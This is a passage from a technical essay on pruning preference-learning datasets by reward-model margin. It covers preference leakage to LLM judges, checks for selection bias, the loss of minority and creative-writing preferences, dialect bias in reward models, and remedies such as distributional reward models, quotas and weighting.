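| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
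| Same company but an older series | 2.8% |

The judges apparently didn't recognise their students, since they did about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to. A small classifier trained for the task could identify the teacher 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers clearly retained features of their teachers' answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove the style, the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% under a newer Gemini judge. Most of the bias seems to come from style and formatting. It was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

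These figures are for students that imitate whole answers. The score fell to 5.2% when the large models only chose between two answers and the students learned from those choices with DPO, which is closer to what pruning involves. For equally good students, that means a win rate of about 52.6% instead of 50%. This bias is small but could still account for a gain of two or three points.

This is an obvious concern with UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 graded its answers and a version of GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval. Any model trained on the dataset, in full or in part, gets some benefit from this overlap. But if a reward model keeps the pairs on which it agrees with GPT-4's grades, the subset may teach GPT-4's preferences more consistently than the full dataset does. This could explain part of the advantage that Deng and colleagues and others found on AlpacaEval. Their experiments can't show how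 much, because that would require a judge from another model family.

### Checks and what each one catches

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset of equal size | gains that come only from using less data | any bias that selection passed on |
| Held-out scorer with different training labels and a different base model | biases of the selecting scorer alone | biases that both scorers share |
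| Two scorers that swap roles | a scorer's advantage on its own scale | biases that both scorers share |
| Language-model judge unrelated to the source of the data | preference leakage | tastes common to most language models |
| Questions with objective answers | gains that exist only in a judge's opinion | changes in tone, style or looks |
| Measurements of length, lists, brightness or colour | the biases someone thought to measure | all other biases |
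| Blind human comparison | biases that people don't share | biases they do share, and small differences |

Swapping the scorers' roles takes only one more selection and training run. A researcher selects one subset with scorer A and one with scorer B, trains a model on each, and grades both models with both scorers. If each scorer gives the higher score to the model trained on its own subset, as PickScore and HPSv2 did on BrushNet, the scores don't show which subset is better. If both give the higher score to the same model, as they did on FLUX.1 Fill, the evidence is much better, because one scorer has rated the model trained on the other's subset above the model trained on its own.

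A held-out scorer is useful only if researchers don't use it to make any decisions, such as choosing a threshold, a learning rate or the best checkpoint. PrefCleanBench used its held-out scorer to make such a choice for one dataset. Researchers can avoid this by making these choices with one scorer and reporting results from another.

A small set of human judgments can also correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, with one answer in each pair coming from a model trained on GPT output. GPT-4 wrongly favoured those answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the others. Warning it about the bias in the prompt didn't help, and neither did paraphrasing the answers, although removing the style had worked in the other experiment. Adjusting its verdicts using a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points. DeDPO uses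 the same idea of measuring an automated judge's error on a few human labels and subtracting it everywhere else.

Human comparisons need many judgments because the differences between models are often small. If people prefer one model 60% of the time, about 200 judgments without ties give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer it 54% of the time, it takes about 1,200. The choice of models matters even more than the number of judgments. A comparison tests the selection only if raters judge a model trained on the selected pairs against one trained on equally many random pairs.

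## What does pruning by score throw away besides errors?

Filtering out pairs with negative margins removes both labelling mistakes and choices that reflect preferences the scorer doesn't reward. Automatic evaluation rarely reveals the loss, because a judge whose scores match the majority's preferences gives high scores to a model that serves only the majority.

### How 70% becomes 100%

Suppose 1,000 people each compare a short answer with a long one, and 700 prefer the short one. The reward model that fits these labels best scores the short answer higher by

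$$\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

Each of the 300 labels for the long answer then has a margin of −0.85, so the filter deletes all of them. The remaining 700 labels are unanimous, so a larger score difference always lowers the loss and no finite one fits best. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that DPO's implicit margin also tends to infinity on such data, for any $\beta$. Real training stops at some finite margin, but the data no longer contain any preference for the long answer. Flipping the 300 labels instead of deleting them would also make the data unanimous, with 1,000 pairs instead of 700.

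If all 1,000 people preferred the short answer and 30% of them clicked the wrong button, the dataset would look the same as if 300 of them had preferred the long one, but deleting those 300 labels would be correct. No scorer that learns from these pairs alone can tell the two cases apart. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, a pairwise comparison doesn't record why someone preferred an answer. A stored preference pair also has no field for the labeller's identity, which would help because accidental clicks should be spread over all the labellers, while a taste for long answers should recur in the same people.

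*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context*. It can also be the instruction the labellers received. In Anthropic-HH, some workers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both parts of the data gets no information about which applied to a given pair. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness part agreed with just 49.5% of the helpfulness labels, so a filter based on it would delete about half of them. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness part scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the test prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving, so a filter based on it would delete about half of the labels that favour the safe answer.

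### How much disagreement comes from error

*Diverging Preferences* examines two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers called a pair divided if annotators preferred different outputs, unless all of them had only slight preferences or saw a tie. This applied to 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and recorded why annotators disagreed. A pair could have several causes, so the shares for each cause add up to more than 100%.

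| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the outputs | 14% | 24% |

Annotators also disagreed about refusals, both over whether the model should have refused and over which of two refusals was better. The largest of the four refusal categories accounted for 20% of the divided MultiPref pairs, but none exceeded 4% in HelpSteer2.

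The error row covers invented facts and broken text that some annotators missed or considered less serious than others did. Even if every such case involved a labelling mistake, errors would contribute to at most a quarter of the disagreements. The samples used to develop the categories were small, about 100 pairs per dataset, so each share could easily be off by seven to ten percentage points. Length is still clearly the most common cause in both datasets, so the 70/30 example is realistic.

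Another way to test for carelessness is to ask people what they based their decision on. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a dataset in which annotators classified posts as hateful, offensive or neither and highlighted the words behind their choice. Most pairs of annotators who disagreed had highlighted largely the same words, and some exactly the same words. They had evidently read the post but applied different thresholds for the labels. The result may not carry over to comparisons between answers, because these labels are for single posts. Researchers could, however, collect the same kind of evidence for preference pairs.

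Pruning removes more minority preferences from some datasets than from others. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) defines minority users as those who agree with the majority vote less than half the time. In TL;DR, individual labellers mostly matched the majority, so pruning has few minority preferences to remove. PersonalLLM, a dataset made for personalisation research, does include minority users by this definition.

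Developers can't reliably use a reward model's margin to find the divided pairs and protect them. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether small absolute margins identified pairs with strong opposing preferences. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2 ratings gave an average score gap of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed and 1.34 where they strongly disagreed. Contested pairs therefore get margins similar to those of clear ones. The filter ranks a contested pair high and keeps it if its single recorded label matches the majority, and removes it if the label comes from the minority.

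### Topics and styles that the scorer doesn't know

A filter also deletes correct labels when the reward model can't score that kind of text accurately. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P tested reward models on creative writing. Trained annotators rated stories, poems, advertisements and other texts, and the researchers kept 1,800 pairs in which the texts were similar in length and had no obvious errors. On average, four standard reward models scored the preferred text higher only 52.7% of the time.

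Accuracy varied widely by genre. For Chinese poetry, it ranged from 18.2% to 81.8%, but nearly all of that genre's figures are multiples of one eleventh, so the sample was probably tiny. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging about 65%. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% is the best score among these three on the English pairs.

Suppose 10% of 100,000 correctly labelled pairs are creative writing, and the scorer agrees with 90% of the other labels but only 52.7% of the creative ones. Removing every pair with a negative margin lowers the creative share to about 6%. Keeping only the pairs with the largest margins lowers it much further. If the margins in both groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 2, the averages that fit these accuracies are about 2.6 for ordinary pairs and 0.14 for creative ones. The top 10% of all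 pairs then have margins above 5, and only about 75 of those 10,000 pairs are creative writing, compared with about 1,000 in a random subset of the same size.

Training can reduce the scorer's weakness on creative writing. In *LitBench* (2025), the best general language models were right about 70% of the time when given only a prompt, and reward models trained on preferences about creative writing did better. A developer who wants to prune creative writing therefore needs a scorer trained on that kind of text, and the full dataset may be the best source of training data.

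An unfamiliar dialect can cause the same problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a program to translate 1,843 test pairs into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, and compared the accuracy of 17 reward models on the original and translated pairs. Every model was less accurate on the translations, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model preferred the refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but after translation it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

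Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74% on the African American Language pairs, so a filter would wrongly delete 26% of them instead of 22%. The loss could be greater when the two outputs differ in dialect, because all 17 models scored the mainstream version of an answer higher on average. But translation software can produce unnatural text, which a reward model might reasonably score lower. On human-written texts, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American Language version a higher average score. The evidence for lower accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models generally score the dialect lower.

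### Answers from overvalued language models

Public preference datasets often contain answers from many language models, and a scorer can favour some of these models more than people do. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, had five reward models score various language models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. They compared the scores with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. An Elo rating, originally used in chess, translates into an expected win rate:

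$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

Here $O$ is the model under suspicion and $R$ is a reference model. If $\hat P(O)$ is the win rate that the reward model's scores imply, the *mismatch degree* is

$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat P(O)-P(O)|}{\max\big(P(O),\,1-P(O)\big)}$$

Reward model scores generally rose with the Elo ratings, but there were large exceptions. The worst was a small Gemma model fine-tuned with SimPO. Zhu and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o-mini and found mismatch degrees from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models, including 0.55 for FsfairX, which Djuhera and colleagues used to filter five datasets. Many of the overvalued models had been trained with preference optimisation, so the reward models may have given higher scores to traits that this kind of training produces.

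Suppose people prefer Gemma's answer to GPT-4o-mini's in 40 of 100 pairs, but the reward model scores Gemma's answer higher in 78, a mismatch of about 0.63. Even if the reward model agrees with all 40 labels for Gemma, it contradicts 38 of the 60 labels for GPT-4o-mini. Pruning those 38 leaves 40 labels for Gemma and 22 for GPT-4o-mini, which raises Gemma's win rate in the data from 40% to 65%.

Zhu and colleagues correct the bias by adding a constant to the overvalued model's scores, chosen so that its average win rate matches the one implied by the Elo ratings. They then relabel the pairs and continue training the reward model on the new labels. This raised a Skywork reward model's accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between answers, from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the uncorrected labels reached 68.9%. Emojis were more common in the chosen outputs before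 the correction (357, compared with 150 in the rejected ones) and more common in the rejected outputs after it (313, compared with 193 in the chosen ones).

The reversal suggests that the method may overcorrect, because the constant lowers the score of every answer from the overvalued model, including the good ones. The method also requires knowing which model wrote each answer. Since Elo ratings average over all Chatbot Arena users, matching them removes the reward model's bias but doesn't help users with minority tastes.

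### Training without pruning also averages minorities away

A defender of pruning can reply that the 30% would have been outvoted even without pruning. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful qualifications. A model trained on the average learns to be direct, which suits the 40% poorly even though their labels were kept.

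Ordinary training also doesn't account for how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when an answer includes this information, and the other 20% gain ten. Including it would help users by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels would favor the answer without it. The researchers prove that the learned scores rank answers by how often they win comparisons, a voting rule called the *Borda count*, so the reward model would learn to give higher scores to answers that leave the grants out.

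Fine-tuning then exaggerates the majority's lead. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the formula behind DPO, which multiplies the starting model's odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference. If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, a 70/30 preference leads to the following results:

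| $\beta$ | Short answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

Even with $\beta$ at 1, a starting model that already writes short answers 80% of the time would end up writing them 90% of the time. The researchers call the extreme case, in which the minority answer almost disappears, *preference collapse*. At the common setting of 0.1, deleting the 300 minority labels would change the ideal result only from 99.98% to 100%. The reply is therefore largely correct for a single model trained in the usual way when the same split holds for every prompt.

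Pruning by score fails when preferences depend on the prompt. Suppose two thirds of the prompts ask for quick facts, where 90% of people want a short answer, and one third ask for tutorials, where only 30% do. Overall, 70% of the labels favour short answers. A scorer that has learned only "short is better" disagrees with 70% of the tutorial labels, so the filter deletes them. The remaining tutorial labels all favour short answers, although most people wanted long ones. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt would learn to write long tutorials from the unpruned data.

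Deleting labels also rules out better training methods later. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with one that rewards variety, so that the model's answers follow the 70/30 split. When they trained Llama-2-7B with $\beta$ at 1, this reduced a measure of the gap between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap fell from 1.53 to 1.33, while the average answer grew from 131 to 256 tokens. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes another method, training a separate reward model for each group of people. As *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues, all such methods work only if the differing preferences can be learned from the data. A developer who has kept only the 700 labels that agree can't use them.

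### What the remedies cost

*Collecting several labels per pair* addresses the problem most directly, but labelling 25,000 pairs four times costs as much as labelling 100,000 pairs once. Four labels can also miss a disagreement, since four people drawn from a population split 70/30 all agree about 25% of the time. Collecting extra labels only for suspect pairs is cheaper. If a quarter of the pairs have negative margins, three more labels for each of them increase the total number of labels by 75%.

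Suppose 95% of people would reject a label that was a mistake, while 70% would reject one that reflects a minority taste. Three new labellers would all reject the mistake 86% of the time and the minority taste 34% of the time. If mistakes and minority tastes are equally common among the suspect pairs, a label that all three reject still has a 29% chance of being sincere.

The extra labels are useful only if developers keep them and train a model that can represent disagreement. HelpSteer2's developers left pairs with high disagreement out of the public release, which has about 10,000 pairs instead of 12,000. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing every annotator's labels separately. But in *Diverging Preferences*, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on all the individual labels was no better at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on than one trained on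 the majority vote.

A *distributional* reward model, which predicts an average score and a spread for each answer, was better at detecting disagreement. A wide spread suggests that people will disagree about the answer. On MultiPref, this raised the detection measure from 0.46 to 0.62 without reducing accuracy. That is still weak detection, so the model can help choose pairs to relabel but shouldn't be the only basis for deciding which ones to keep. An earlier version from Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.55 in the same test, but it predicted preferences with only 53% accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary reward model.

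*Quotas by topic* require no new labels. The developer sorts the prompts into topics and keeps the same share of each, which would preserve about 1,000 creative pairs in the earlier example. This lowers the average margin somewhat. Within each topic, the developer still selects pairs with the same scorer, which is close to chance on creative writing, and quotas don't protect the preferences of the 30% who want long answers. FiFA's limit on pairs per prompt and its bonus for unusual prompts have the same weakness.

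Song and colleagues used a narrower rule in their Anthropic-HH audit, where deleting by score alone would have removed thousands of valid pairs. They linked every prompt to its 15 most similar prompts and kept any prompt that appeared in no more than one other prompt's list. This protected the most isolated 1.5% of prompts. These were about as likely to have errors as the rest, so the rule spared only 39 confirmed errors.

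Developers can learn what the filter removes by having people check a random sample of the discarded pairs. A sample of 200 gives an estimate of the share of valid labels that is accurate to about seven percentage points. If three people read each pair, that takes 600 judgments, which is few compared with labelling a dataset. The checkers should be able to answer that the two outputs suit different users, because a forced choice would only record the majority preference again. A sample this small can miss rare groups. If one group's preferences make up 5% of the discards, only about ten of the 200 pairs will reflect them, so the developer may need separate samples for particular topics or languages.

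*Weighting in place of deletion* keeps the best-fitting score difference finite. If each of the 300 minority labels in the first example gets a weight $w$, the result is $\log(0.7/0.3w)$:

| Weight of the minority labels | Apparent preference for short answers | Best-fitting score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 3.15 |
| 0 (deletion) | 100% | unbounded |

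A small weight still hides most of the minority, as an experiment with national preferences shows. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used English-language conversations that people from seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, had rated. They treated the labels that a general reward model contradicts as the ones most specific to a country. Their method keeps those pairs and drops many that the general model already predicts, the reverse of ordinary pruning. It then reduces the weight of the remaining pairs as the contradiction grows:

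$$W = \min\big(e^{m/\beta},\,1\big)$$

where $m$ is the general model's margin and $\beta$ here controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta$ at 1, a margin of −0.5 gives a weight of 0.61 and a margin of −2 gives 0.14.

Reward models trained on the selected pairs, with these weights, matched 63.7% of each country's labels on average. Models trained on random subsets of the same size, with the same weights, matched 60.3%, so pairs that an ordinary filter would delete can be more useful than random ones. Without the weights, models trained on the contradicted pairs alone matched only 46.9%. With a larger reward model, selection and weighting together did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on all of a country's pairs.

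Weighting pairs without removing any shows more clearly what the minority loses. On test pairs where the general reward model contradicted the country's label, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from zero to 27.4%, but fine-tuning with reduced weights raised it only to 18.2%. Accuracy started at zero because training began from the same reward model used to choose these pairs. Oh and colleagues don't consider high accuracy on these pairs desirable in itself, because some of the contradicted labels may be errors or extreme views.

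Weights can also correct for who did the labelling, as in opinion polls. If a group makes up 30% of users but only 10% of labellers, the developer can give its labels a weight of 3 and all other labels a weight of 0.78. The uneven weights make the estimates less precise, as if the dataset had shrunk by about 31%. Weighting requires information about the labellers, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that developers of major models have almost stopped publishing such details since 2022. Developers also have to apply the weights before pruning, because weighting can't restore a group whose labels the filter has already deleted.
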